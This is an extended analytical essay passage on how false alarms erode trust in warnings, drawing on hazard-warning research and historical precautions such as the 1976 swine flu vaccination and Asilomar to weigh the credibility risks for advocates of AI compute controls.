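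A disaster may also persuade people to take precautions, as an advocate would. In the flood model, an unforeseen flood reduces trust in forecasters but leaves people with a vivid memory of the damage, so they may prepare more or less than before. Sawada and colleagues also found that the best policy depends heavily on which mistake people resent more. When they assumed that a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood, forecasters had to set a fairly high threshold for warnings. An advocate who thinks only about false alarms is implicitly making a more extreme assumption, that missing a disaster doesn't reduce trust at all.

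After an irreversible catastrophe, advocates may have no chance to give another warning. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports three speakers who argued that failures of AI safety allow no second chances. If they are right, silence would carry no reputational cost after such a failure, but the credibility it preserved would have no value either. This is not true of every disaster that advocates worry about. An attack that killed a hundred people would meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but the government would still need good advice afterward.

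### False alarms and missed eruptions

Volcanologists have recently assigned costs to both kinds of mistake. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a machine-learning model that uses seismic data to estimate whether a volcano will erupt within 48 hours. They ran it on past records from five volcanoes that were not in its training data and counted the false alarms and missed eruptions at different warning thresholds. They then assigned a cost C to each false alarm and a loss L to each missed eruption.

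Their most striking case is Mount Ontake in Japan, which erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. They put the cost of closing the trails at $1 million a day and the loss from a missed eruption at $400 million. The model would have caught the eruption and raised 40 false alarms, reducing losses by about 90%, because 40 days of needless closure cost a tenth as much as the disaster. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the saving was about 36% over roughly a decade. The researchers conclude that forecasters should worry more about missing eruptions than about being right as often as possible.

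That conclusion depends on people obeying the alerts. Ardid and colleagues assume that they do, and leave a "dynamic trust variable" to later work. A rough calculation shows that a small, repeated loss of trust could remove most of the forecasts' value. Suppose all 40 false alarms at Ontake came before the eruption, and each lowered the response rate by two percentage points, starting from 100%. Only a fifth of people would then heed the alert for the eruption itself. The forecasts would avert $80 million of the loss, at a cost of about $24 million in needless precautions, and the saving would drop from 90% to about 14%. These figures for trust are again illustrative, and officials can close a trail whether or not hikers believe the alerts.

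The study also offers some support for issuing warnings. Ardid and colleagues report that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe to have been justified, though no major eruption followed. The failures to warn at Ontake, Whakaari and Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which erupted in 1985, drew lasting criticism. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and in all of them the source of the danger was known to exist.

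Advocates of compute controls can't apply the result directly, because a training cap could last years, while a trail closure lasts days. Ontake's cost-loss ratio also comes from a known death toll, whereas the loss from an AI catastrophe is a guess and its probability is disputed. Ardid and colleagues say that accepting many false alarms makes economic sense only over a long enough period. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, the cumulative cost of acting on forecasts eventually exceeded the cost of doing nothing, because no damaging eruption had occurred. They reasonably treat this as luck, since Ruapehu will erupt again, but a critic of compute controls would not accept luck as the explanation for a decade without an AI catastrophe.

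### When the stakes are enormous

Some advocates think that reputation hardly matters compared with the possible end of civilisation. On this view, anyone who believes there is a 5% chance of this should ask for the control and put up with the ridicule.

The formula only partly supports this argument. If L is a thousand times larger, a premium of 20 becomes negligible. But the next warning may concern a catastrophe just as large, in which case L′ grows by the same factor and the expected harm from lost trust grows in proportion to the benefit. If the premium is ignored and L′ equals L, the control is worth supporting when P × e is greater than (1 − P) × d × Q. With the earlier numbers, a fully effective control meets this condition as long as d is below about 0.53, and one that averts half the loss meets it as long as d is below about 0.26.

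Advocates cannot lose more trust than they have. If officials act on only one warning in ten, d cannot exceed 0.1, and the loss from reduced trust in the original example is at most 9.5. A campaigner whom ministers already ignore therefore has less to lose than a scientist they consult, unless the campaigner's mistake also discredits the scientist.

Staying silent to protect credibility makes sense only if the advocate expects a better occasion to speak, with stronger evidence or a more effective control. If the next warning is no more likely to be right than this one, and the next control would be no more effective, then Q equals P. In that case, when the stakes are large enough to make the premium negligible, a fully effective control always passes the test, because d cannot be greater than 1. An advocate who stayed silent anyway would have the same reasons for silence next time, and so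 would never use the credibility they had protected.

There may be a later occasion worth saving credibility for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but proposes deferring action on some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them, provided that safety research speeds up along with AI. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave too little time to respond. An advocate who decides to save credibility for later should therefore be able to say what evidence would be enough to speak up, and why there would still be time to build the control.

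## How much trust a false alarm costs, from research on hazard warnings

Nobody has measured how much a false alarm about AI lowers the response rate to the next warning (d in the formula above). The closest evidence comes from severe weather. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and some places get many more of them than others, so researchers can check whether people who get more false alarms pay less attention to warnings. Other researchers have studied hurricane evacuations or run laboratory games. The results conflict, but they put rough limits on how much trust people lose after false alarms about ordinary hazards.

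Forecasters track the false-alarm ratio, the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

### Tornado deaths and protective action

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill and injure more people where the false-alarm ratio is higher, as would be expected if false alarms make people ignore warnings. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

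These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the response rate falls. Suppose 60% of people normally take shelter and all of them survive, so the other 40% account for every death. A rise in deaths of 12% to 29% then means the unsheltered share has grown to between about 45% and 52%, so the response rate has fallen by about 5 to 12 percentage points. Shelter doesn't save everyone, so the true fall would have to be larger to produce the same number of extra deaths.

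The weakness is that Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. A place with a poor forecasting record may differ from other places in ways that make tornadoes deadlier, whether or not its residents have stopped heeding warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. The survey covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010, and usually reached people within a month. The researchers compared the answers with each county's official false-alarm ratio over about three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) were about 18% lower. For example, if 60%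 of people acted in one county, about 55% would act in a county with the higher ratio. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct evidence that false alarms change behaviour, but urged significant caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview. Two-thirds of the respondents were women and nearly a third were over 65. Most had just lived through a real tornado, since only two of the 17 events were plain false alarms. People may feel differently about sirens in the month after a tornado.

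A much larger study later did not find the effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported on four online surveys, run in 2016, of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people reported taking action. They concluded that a forecaster who is undecided about issuing a warning should issue it.

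The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Based on the standard errors in the two papers, the southeastern data are consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for each ten-point increase in the ratio, while Trainor's data are consistent with a fall of between 6% and 29%. These ranges barely overlap, so neither chance nor the bunching of southeastern county ratios around 88%, which makes an effect harder to detect, explains the disagreement very well.

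Memory may partly explain the difference between the studies. Trainor's interviewers asked about a particular storm a few weeks earlier, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado that could have been years ago, and counted collecting supplies as action. Vague memories would make a real effect harder to detect. Lim's study has the better sample, but Trainor's has the better measurement, so sample size alone shouldn't decide between them.

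### What people count as a false alarm

Few people know how often their local warnings are wrong. In Trainor's survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Lim's respondents guessed 39% on average, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. In both studies, people's guesses were almost unrelated to the actual record.

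This makes Trainor's result rather strange, because people in counties with worse warning records acted on warnings less often, even though they didn't believe their warnings were worse. They may have learned to discount sirens without counting false alarms, or something else about those counties may explain both the poor record and the inaction. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

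Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action, with odds about 8% higher for each ten points on their own estimate of the false alarm rate. They called this counterintuitive and left it to later work. One possibility is that the action shapes the belief, because people who take shelter are more likely to remember that no tornado came than people who don't.

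Respondents were also fairly forgiving when asked directly. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Their main feelings were relief and gratitude. But 55% said they would look for more information before acting, which can be dangerous when a tornado is minutes away. In Carnation, a town where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. A survey that measures only whether people acted would not detect this kind of delay.

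How much trust a false alarm loses depends a lot on whether people think the forecaster had a good reason for the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a sensible forecast that did not come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning with no proper basis, and a few of them said that officials had lied. The National Weather Service would classify both kinds of warning the same way.

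The same warning could also look justified in one town and unnecessary in the next. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but the damage on land depended on the tide, the seabed and the shape of each stretch of coast.

American tornado warnings once covered whole counties, so they reached many people who were a safe distance from the storm. In October 2007 the Weather Service began drawing warnings around the storm itself. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* gives an expected reduction of 70% to 75% in the area warned. Simmons and Sutter used data from before the change, and Lim and colleagues used data from after it. People may have become more tolerant of false alarms because more of the warnings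 they received were for storms near them. No study has tested this, but it would explain some of the conflict between the studies.

People can also regard a near miss as proof that the danger was real. Dow (1998) described research with Susan Cutter on Bertha and Fran, two hurricanes that prompted evacuations of the South Carolina coast in 1996. Residents saw both hurricanes hit North Carolina instead. Trainor and colleagues list the study among those that found no cry-wolf effect, even though officials had evacuated people unnecessarily twice in one season. LeClerc (2014) reports in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that Dow and Cutter's evacuees mostly wanted to judge the risk for themselves and felt that official warnings took no account of their circumstances. LeClerc also cites an older review of hurricane evacuations, in which most people who had left needlessly said they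 would leave again.

In theory, false alarms make people respond less to warnings by reducing their trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) presented an earlier version under the same title, using an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Unlike the other two surveys, theirs found that people's impressions of warning accuracy partly follow the actual record. The evidence is weakest for the step from trust to response, because the warning was hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by saying they would shelter.

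### Laboratory games with wrong forecasts

Experiments avoid the problem of unusual counties because the experimenter sets the false-alarm rate directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage a road-maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 of play money salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Most of them got advice from a computer, which recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached 10% for some students and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. The share of false alarms fell from 68% with the 10% threshold to 53% with the 40% threshold.

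LeClerc's thesis gives the full results for 354 students. Salting cost a fifth of the penalty, so the correct threshold for advising it was a 20% chance of freezing. Students who got advice based on this threshold made the recommended choice 11% more often than students who got no advice. With a 30% threshold, which gave slightly fewer false alarms, they made it 10% more often. When the advice based on the 20% threshold also included the probability of freezing, they made it 20% more often. Adding the probability therefore improved decisions more than slightly reducing false alarms did.

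Students given advice at the highest warning threshold got the fewest false alarms and expressed the most trust, 2.8 on a six-point scale against 2.3 for those who got the most false alarms. But they followed the advice no more often than people without it would have by chance, perhaps because it had failed to warn them of so many freezing nights. A poll showing that officials still trust AI safety advocates would therefore be weak evidence that those officials would act on the next warning.

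Two findings from LeClerc's earlier experiments are more worrying for someone without an established record. Students given bare advice abandoned it after only three nights on average. When they saw a run of poor forecasts first, their trust did not recover after the forecasts improved.

Bolton and Katok tested the form of the warning more thoroughly. They put 240 students into eight groups of 30, and each student played 100 rounds of the game from the last section, with a possible loss of 100 tokens in each round. Four groups could pay 25 tokens to avoid the loss, and the other four could pay 75. Losses occurred in half the rounds on average, so without a forecast it made sense to pay the low price and refuse the high one. At each price, one group got no forecast, one got the probability of a loss in that round, one got only a recommendation, and one got both.

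When the forecast warranted a departure from the usual choice, students who saw the probability chose correctly much more often than those who got only a recommendation. The figures were 88% against 62% at the high price and 94% against 68% at the low price. Recommendations to carry on as usual did somewhat better.

Wrong forecasts accounted for some of the gap. After each one, the odds that a student would follow a later recommendation to depart from the usual choice fell by about 9%, or about 5% for students who could see probabilities. If the response rate starts at 60%, a single wrong forecast therefore lowers it by one or two percentage points. Students also improved with practice, which offset much of the loss. In a second study with 118 students, explaining how the advice was worked out reduced the effect of wrong forecasts a little, but giving the probability reduced it more.

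These numbers cover more than false alarms in the usual sense, because Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including those that favoured taking the risk and were followed by a loss. If the chance of a loss was spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as one of their benchmarks implies, about nine-tenths of the wrong forecasts at the high price were of this kind, and most people would call them missed disasters. At the low price, most of the wrong forecasts were real false alarms. But students usually chose to pay at that price, so the advice they grew reluctant to follow was advice to stop paying.

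The experiment shows that people who see a forecaster make mistakes gradually return to what they would have done without the forecast. Neither half of it therefore clearly shows that people who have paid for an unnecessary precaution are less willing to pay again.

Newer work has not settled the argument. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that warnings about hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting early action over time, and that openness from the agencies helps to keep trust. That is a reasonable reading of half the literature, but the southeastern surveys do not support it.

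### How a compute control differs from a tornado warning

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. At about $11.50 an hour, half an hour in the basement costs a family of four around $23. People easily forgive a mistake of that size, but a training cap could cost a single company billions of dollars, with losses continuing for years.

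People under a tornado warning also find out quickly that they are safe, and the relief seems to soften any annoyance. A compute control comes with no such all-clear. If it is still in force after five years without a disaster, companies are still paying for it and advocates may well be saying that the danger is growing, so there is little relief to soften the annoyance.

Hazard warnings and AI warnings also have different audiences. Companies under a training cap would gain if officials ignored the next warning, while no industry makes money when people ignore sirens. Each resident also decides alone whether to go to the basement, whereas a minister who supports a second cap has to persuade colleagues who remember the first. A few colleagues who have lost trust may be enough to block the second cap even if the average loss of trust is small, or they may make no difference if it has a comfortable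 majority without them.

These differences all suggest that a false alarm about compute would reduce trust more than a false alarm about a tornado. But an advocate who wins one cap that proves needless has given only one false alarm, whereas counties in the southeastern surveys had received an average of 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and students in the laboratory saw dozens of wrong forecasts. If each mistake lowers trust by a point or two, as in Bolton and Katok's game, a single mistake would make little difference.

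But it would also be the only result anyone had seen. The Weather Service can keep its audience even though three out of four tornado warnings are false, because the fourth is followed by a real tornado that people see on television. The closest match in the data is the roughly 30% of Lim's respondents whose counties had not had a correct tornado warning in five years. They show no sign of having responded less than others, but they knew that tornadoes exist and that forecasters had correctly predicted them elsewhere. Advocates of compute controls cannot point to a catastrophe they correctly predicted.

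If officials reasoned perfectly, the trust they lost in an advocate after one quiet outcome would depend on how likely the advocate had said disaster was. Suppose an official thinks the advocate is equally likely to be calibrated or to be an alarmist whose predicted disasters never happen. If the advocate had put the chance of disaster at 5%, a calibrated forecaster would see a quiet outcome 95% of the time and an alarmist would see one every time. After a quiet outcome, the official's confidence that the advocate is calibrated should drop from 50% to just under 49%. If the advocate had said 90%, it should drop to 9%.

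So how much trust an advocate should rationally lose depends almost entirely on how certain they sounded. The laboratory results are consistent with this, since people kept more trust in stated probabilities than in bare recommendations. But a law includes no probability. It looks the same whether its supporters thought the danger 5% or 90% likely, and an official may remember the law long after forgetting the estimate.

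### A working range

The table expresses the main results as falls in the response rate from a starting rate of 60%. The conversion for tornado casualties relies on the assumption about shelter made above. The other conversions use the papers' estimates directly.

| Study | What changes | Change in the response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Local false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher | Falls by at least 5 to 12 points |
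| Trainor and colleagues | County ratio 10 points higher | Falls by about 5 points |
| Lim and colleagues | County ratio 10 points higher | Rises by about 1 point, which could be chance |
| Bolton and Katok | One more wrong forecast | Falls by 1 to 2 points |

False alarms more likely than not make people trust or heed later warnings less. Casualty records, one behavioural survey, one trust survey and the laboratory games support this, while the hurricane research and the largest tornado surveys found no effect. Nobody has good evidence that false alarms make people respond more. Lim's odd result about perceptions comes closest, but the causation there may well run the other way.

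For ordinary hazards, a d between 0 and 0.2 is defensible. The lower end comes from Lim and colleagues. The upper end comes from extrapolating Trainor's estimate to a 40-point gap in false alarm rates, roughly the difference between a county where half the warnings are false and one where 90% are. Over that gap, the response rate would fall from 60% to about 40%. The true value could be higher, because Trainor's figures for sheltering alone show a steeper drop, though they come from one small survey. For a single false alarm that disrupted people's lives little, about 0.02 is more plausible than 0.2.

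In the illustrative case from the last section, the fully effective control is worth supporting anywhere in this range, but the studies don't establish whether d is below about 0.05, as it must be for the half-effective control to be worth supporting. The evidence is therefore less useful to advocates with a doubtful proposal than to those whose proposal is very good or plainly poor.

None of these studies gives a number for a compute control. Their subjects were households and students facing brief, repeated dangers, and nobody has followed a group of legislators through one expensive precaution that lasted for years and proved unnecessary. There is also very little evidence in them on how long lost trust stays lost, which Trainor and colleagues list as an open question. This matters because a decade may pass between one AI warning and the next. None of them tested whether one forecaster's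 false alarm makes people ignore another, which matters to advocates who never asked for a cap. An advocate could reasonably start from 0 to 0.2 and raise the figure for a control that is expensive and bitterly opposed, but the size of that adjustment would be a guess.

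## Costly precautions later called needless, and what happened to those who urged them

Government programmes cost a great deal and have organised opponents, so they resemble compute controls more closely than storm warnings do. No such case gives a value for d, but the history shows who suffered when a precaution seemed needless. It could be the person who had urged it, an institution that lost the public's trust, or the people left unprepared for the next danger, and often one suffered without the others.

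### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that experts took the outbreak so seriously because, as far as they knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain, and new strains typically surfaced late in one flu season and returned in force the next.

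David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating everyone in the country before winter. President Ford agreed and asked Congress for $135 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the US $7 billion and $3.9 billion. By the cost-loss rule, a vaccine that prevented losses that large would have been worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above 2% to 4%.

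The Fort Dix virus never spread. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the CDC suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By then the CDC had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, which probably cost it about as much again.

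Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, asked two Harvard professors to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), they accept that the government had to respond somehow, but think all-out action was a mistake without clearer evidence of danger. Their main criticism, in the chapter *Reflections*, is that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. Manufacturers had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine, so they needed the first decision within two weeks, but the second could have waited. The government could have had the vaccine made and started injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. One of Sencer's advisers had suggested something similar, but the committee never properly discussed it.

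Almost everyone Sencer consulted had told him that a pandemic was less likely than not. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that he or his superiors had considered what would happen to the CDC's reputation if none came. Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic with a four-box table showing a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a failure. This logic sets both the premium and the cost of lost trust in the formula above to zero.

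Sencer was also proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. His refusal made it harder for Ford to change course, because Ford had heard only that a pandemic was possible, and that remained true however many months passed without a case.

Califano dismissed Sencer in early 1977, though Sencer later ran New York City's health department. The damage to the CDC's reputation was probably more serious. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered "above suspicion", and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected the damage to last some years, and thought people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine.

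The next flu warnings fared better than that prediction suggests. When another strain, Russian flu, appeared in 1977, the government proposed a small programme for people at high risk. Neustadt and Fineberg considered it sensible, though they suspected it was small partly because manufacturers feared lawsuits. When a new swine flu arrived in 2009, journalists brought up 1976, and Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) called the earlier reaction "overwrought". The government still paid for vaccine development in May and left the decision to vaccinate until later, much as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended.

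### The 2009 pandemic and the missing masks

The 2009 virus spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June. It killed more than 12,000 Americans in about a year and hospitalized some 270,000. Most cases were mild, however, and governments had planned for something much worse. The warning had overstated the severity of a real danger, but many people remembered it as a false alarm.

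In France, critics attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for spending €382 million on masks, vaccines and other supplies. WHO faced a more damaging charge from two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who argued that it had loosened its definition of a pandemic shortly before the outbreak, so that a virus no longer had to be completely new or cause severe disease. According to Inside Story, they blamed rigid planning and rejected talk of a conspiracy with drug companies. Others were harsher, especially after the *British Medical Journal* reported in 2010 that experts who helped write WHO's guidance had taken money from vaccine and drug makers.

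Harvey Fineberg, who had helped investigate the 1976 programme, also chaired the official review of WHO's response. His committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct, but it faulted WHO for confusing definitions and for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret. These failings would have done harm even if the forecast had been perfect, because they gave people reason to suspect that the warning was dishonest. The committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

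France let its mask stockpile shrink over the next decade. It had 1 billion surgical masks and 600 million of the more protective FFP2 masks in 2010. By early 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, it had 150 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks. The authorities had decided in 2011 not to replenish the stock, to save money on buying and storing it. They planned to rely more on Chinese suppliers and left employers to decide whether to keep their own masks. Britain and the US also let supplies run down.

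Budget cuts after the financial crisis and the expiry of masks also contributed, so the false alarm does not explain all of this. Officials still believed a pandemic could happen. In 2016 the British government ran a three-day exercise with more than 950 people, simulating a flu outbreak that infected half the population, and learned that the health service would collapse. Britain still entered 2020 badly short of protective equipment. A stockpile needs money every year, and after 2009 a politician who cut it could expect little criticism. The response rate can therefore fall even when people still believe the warning.

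This is a worrying precedent for advocates who want governments to prepare controls on AI without imposing them yet. A chip registry or an inspectorate would also need funding every year, and after a decade without incident that funding would be easy to cut.

Bachelot's reputation recovered once France ran out of masks. Commentators who had mocked her spending now praised her foresight, and she returned to government in July 2020 as culture minister.

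### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. They had no evidence that this had happened, and said the danger was only potential.

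Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

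Scientists did more and more of the experiments as the controls were relaxed, and no known outbreak followed. This is unusually good evidence that the original fear was exaggerated. If the rules had stayed as strict as they were in 1976, their defenders could have credited them with preventing a disaster.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it and argued publicly that the dangers were imaginary. The pause delayed the experiments it covered by only about seven months, but the letter also drew the attention of politicians. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of Harvard's experiments for months, and members of Congress introduced bills that many biologists thought far too restrictive, though none passed. Watson's complaint was therefore partly about the political reaction to a modest request, and an advocate of a narrow compute control might come to regret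 a similar reaction.

Even so, the main advocates kept their standing. Berg shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1980. In 2015 he and David Baltimore, another signatory, joined a call to hold off editing human genes in ways that children would inherit. Few people dismissed them for having been wrong about recombinant DNA, and Baltimore chaired an international summit on human gene editing that December. A Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, edited embryos anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018, but other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

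Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause in their own field, which set back their own research somewhat. This made it hard to accuse them of being careless with other people's money or of misunderstanding the science. Some AI researchers who support compute controls could defend themselves in a similar way, but a campaigner with no stake in AI development could not.

### The evacuation of southern Guadeloupe

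La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Ardid and colleagues mistakenly place its 1976 evacuation on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name.

After a year of earthquakes, the Guadeloupe volcano began to explode on 8 July 1976. By the following March there had been 26 explosions, according to Beauducel (2008). All were phreatic, caused by heated groundwater turning to steam. If magma had reached the surface, the eruption could have been far deadlier. In 1902 an eruption of Mont Pelée, on nearby Martinique, killed about 28,000 people.

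The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff announced in mid-July that the population was in no danger, then left the island. A month later, two other scientists, Robert Brousse and John Tomblin, advised an evacuation, and the authorities moved about 73,000 people. Beauducel notes that the French president had already demanded "zero fatality". Like Stallones's table, that demand left no room for weighing the cost of a precaution. Most of the evacuees stayed away until December, and the magma never reached the surface.

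People still disagree about whether the evacuation was justified. Ardid and colleagues report that later opinion was favorable. SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique* reports that many people came to think it unnecessary or greatly exaggerated, but that scientists on the island now take the opposite view. So an advocate may eventually persuade the experts but not the people who had to leave home.

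Tazieff had been right that the eruption would stay phreatic (steam-driven), but Claude Allègre, head of the Paris institute that ran the island's observatory, removed him from his post there after the two fell out publicly. Neither man suffered lasting disgrace. Tazieff later became the French minister responsible for preventing natural disasters, and Allègre became education minister.

Their quarrel did more harm to other people's confidence in volcanologists. *Improving crisis decisionmaking at times of uncertain volcanic unrest Guadeloupe 1976* describes a bitter public dispute and a lack of trust in the available expertise. It attributes the uncertainty behind the dispute partly to poor monitoring and little knowledge of the volcano's past. Preparedness later improved because the government spent more on monitoring and research.

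Nobody knows how well residents would respond to another warning, because La Soufrière has not forced a comparable evacuation since. Reghezza-Zitt, Benitez and Devès (2020), in *Vivre avec la mémoire de la catastrophe*, found that witnesses still had vivid, emotional memories closely tied to particular places forty years after the evacuation.

### Dated predictions of climate catastrophe

Sencer and Brousse each made one famous call. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) looked for a pattern across 79 predictions of catastrophe from climate change, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed, and all 48 predictions had been wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where Rode and Fischbeck work.

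About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists acknowledged it in 81% of their forecasts, but non-scientists did so in fewer than half. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty also produced fewer web search results, so the public was most likely to see the forecasts that would look worst if they failed.

Rode and Fischbeck also observe that the predicted catastrophe is always about twenty years away. The average was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made later, but individual predictions varied widely. Even if all 11 early predictions had expired, at least 37 of the later ones must have expired too, so those were set about twenty years ahead at most. Many people were evidently willing to predict a date soon enough that they could be embarrassed if it passed without a catastrophe.

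The study is weaker on trust, because counting search results measures only how visible a forecast was. Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures can discredit climate science, including the work of scientists who never predicted an apocalypse, which is plausible but which they didn't measure. Over the same half-century, governments went from largely ignoring climate change to signing the Paris Agreement. Climate scientists had also predicted rising temperatures, which people could check, and this may have protected their reputations when more dramatic forecasts failed. Rode recommends this approach, saying that anyone who wants people to believe big predictions must first show that they "can make little predictions".

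The biologist Paul Ehrlich, one of the forecasters Rode criticises, remained famous after his prediction failed. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of worldwide famine and hundreds of millions of deaths. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist who warned about population growth* reports that the book sold 3 million copies and that *60 Minutes* was still interviewing him in 2023. His critics called him a Chicken Little who never admitted his mistakes. An advocate whose prediction fails can thus keep an audience but give opponents an example to use against everyone else in the field.

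### Who lost what, and who kept their credibility

| Case | Personal standing | Trust in institutions | Later preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Sencer lost his job but later ran another health department | The CDC lost much of its good name with journalists | Better disease surveillance, more caution about mass vaccination |
| Influenza, 2009 | Critics mocked Bachelot until 2020 | WHO faced accusations of bias and secrecy | France's mask stocks collapsed |
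| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Berg and Baltimore kept theirs | Little sign of lasting damage | Scientists used the pause as a model for later warnings |
| La Soufrière, 1976 | Tazieff lost his post, though his forecast was right | The public quarrel damaged trust in experts | More money for monitoring |
| Climate predictions | Ehrlich stayed famous, but critics mocked him | Not measured | Not measured |

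Personal disgrace was the least lasting of these losses, though it is probably the one advocates notice most. Sencer, Bachelot and Tazieff all returned to senior posts. France's shortage of masks did much more harm, and it happened even though hardly anyone had decided that pandemics were a myth. Advocates who want to measure the harm from a false alarm should therefore look at budgets and staffing as well as opinion polls.

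The table also shows that a false alarm can leave people better prepared. Hansen and Tickner credit the 1976 programme with creating a national disease surveillance system and teaching officials how to respond quickly. The formula leaves out these benefits of the precaution, though they would have been little comfort to the people the vaccine harmed.

Berg's group fared best, and it differed from Sencer in several ways. The scientists admitted that they were guessing, while Sencer urged immediate action on a possibility and would not say how likely it was. They risked their own work by calling for a pause, which was short and led to a meeting at which they could change their minds. They also supported easing the rules as evidence accumulated, whereas the CDC stopped vaccinating only when the side effects forced it to.

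There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most. Berg's group also had an advantage that had little to do with its conduct, because biotechnology soon became a great success and its pioneers had good reason to remember Asilomar fondly. People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they become rich despite the delay. That might help advocates of compute controls if AI companies prosper anyway, but not with a company that blames a cap for its failure.

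### How often the critics are right

These cases are famous because they led to inquiries, lawsuits or public quarrels, so they are far from a random sample. Few people write books about a precaution that quietly worked, or about a needless one that cost little. Estimating how often precautions prove needless would require a complete list of precautions, which nobody has.

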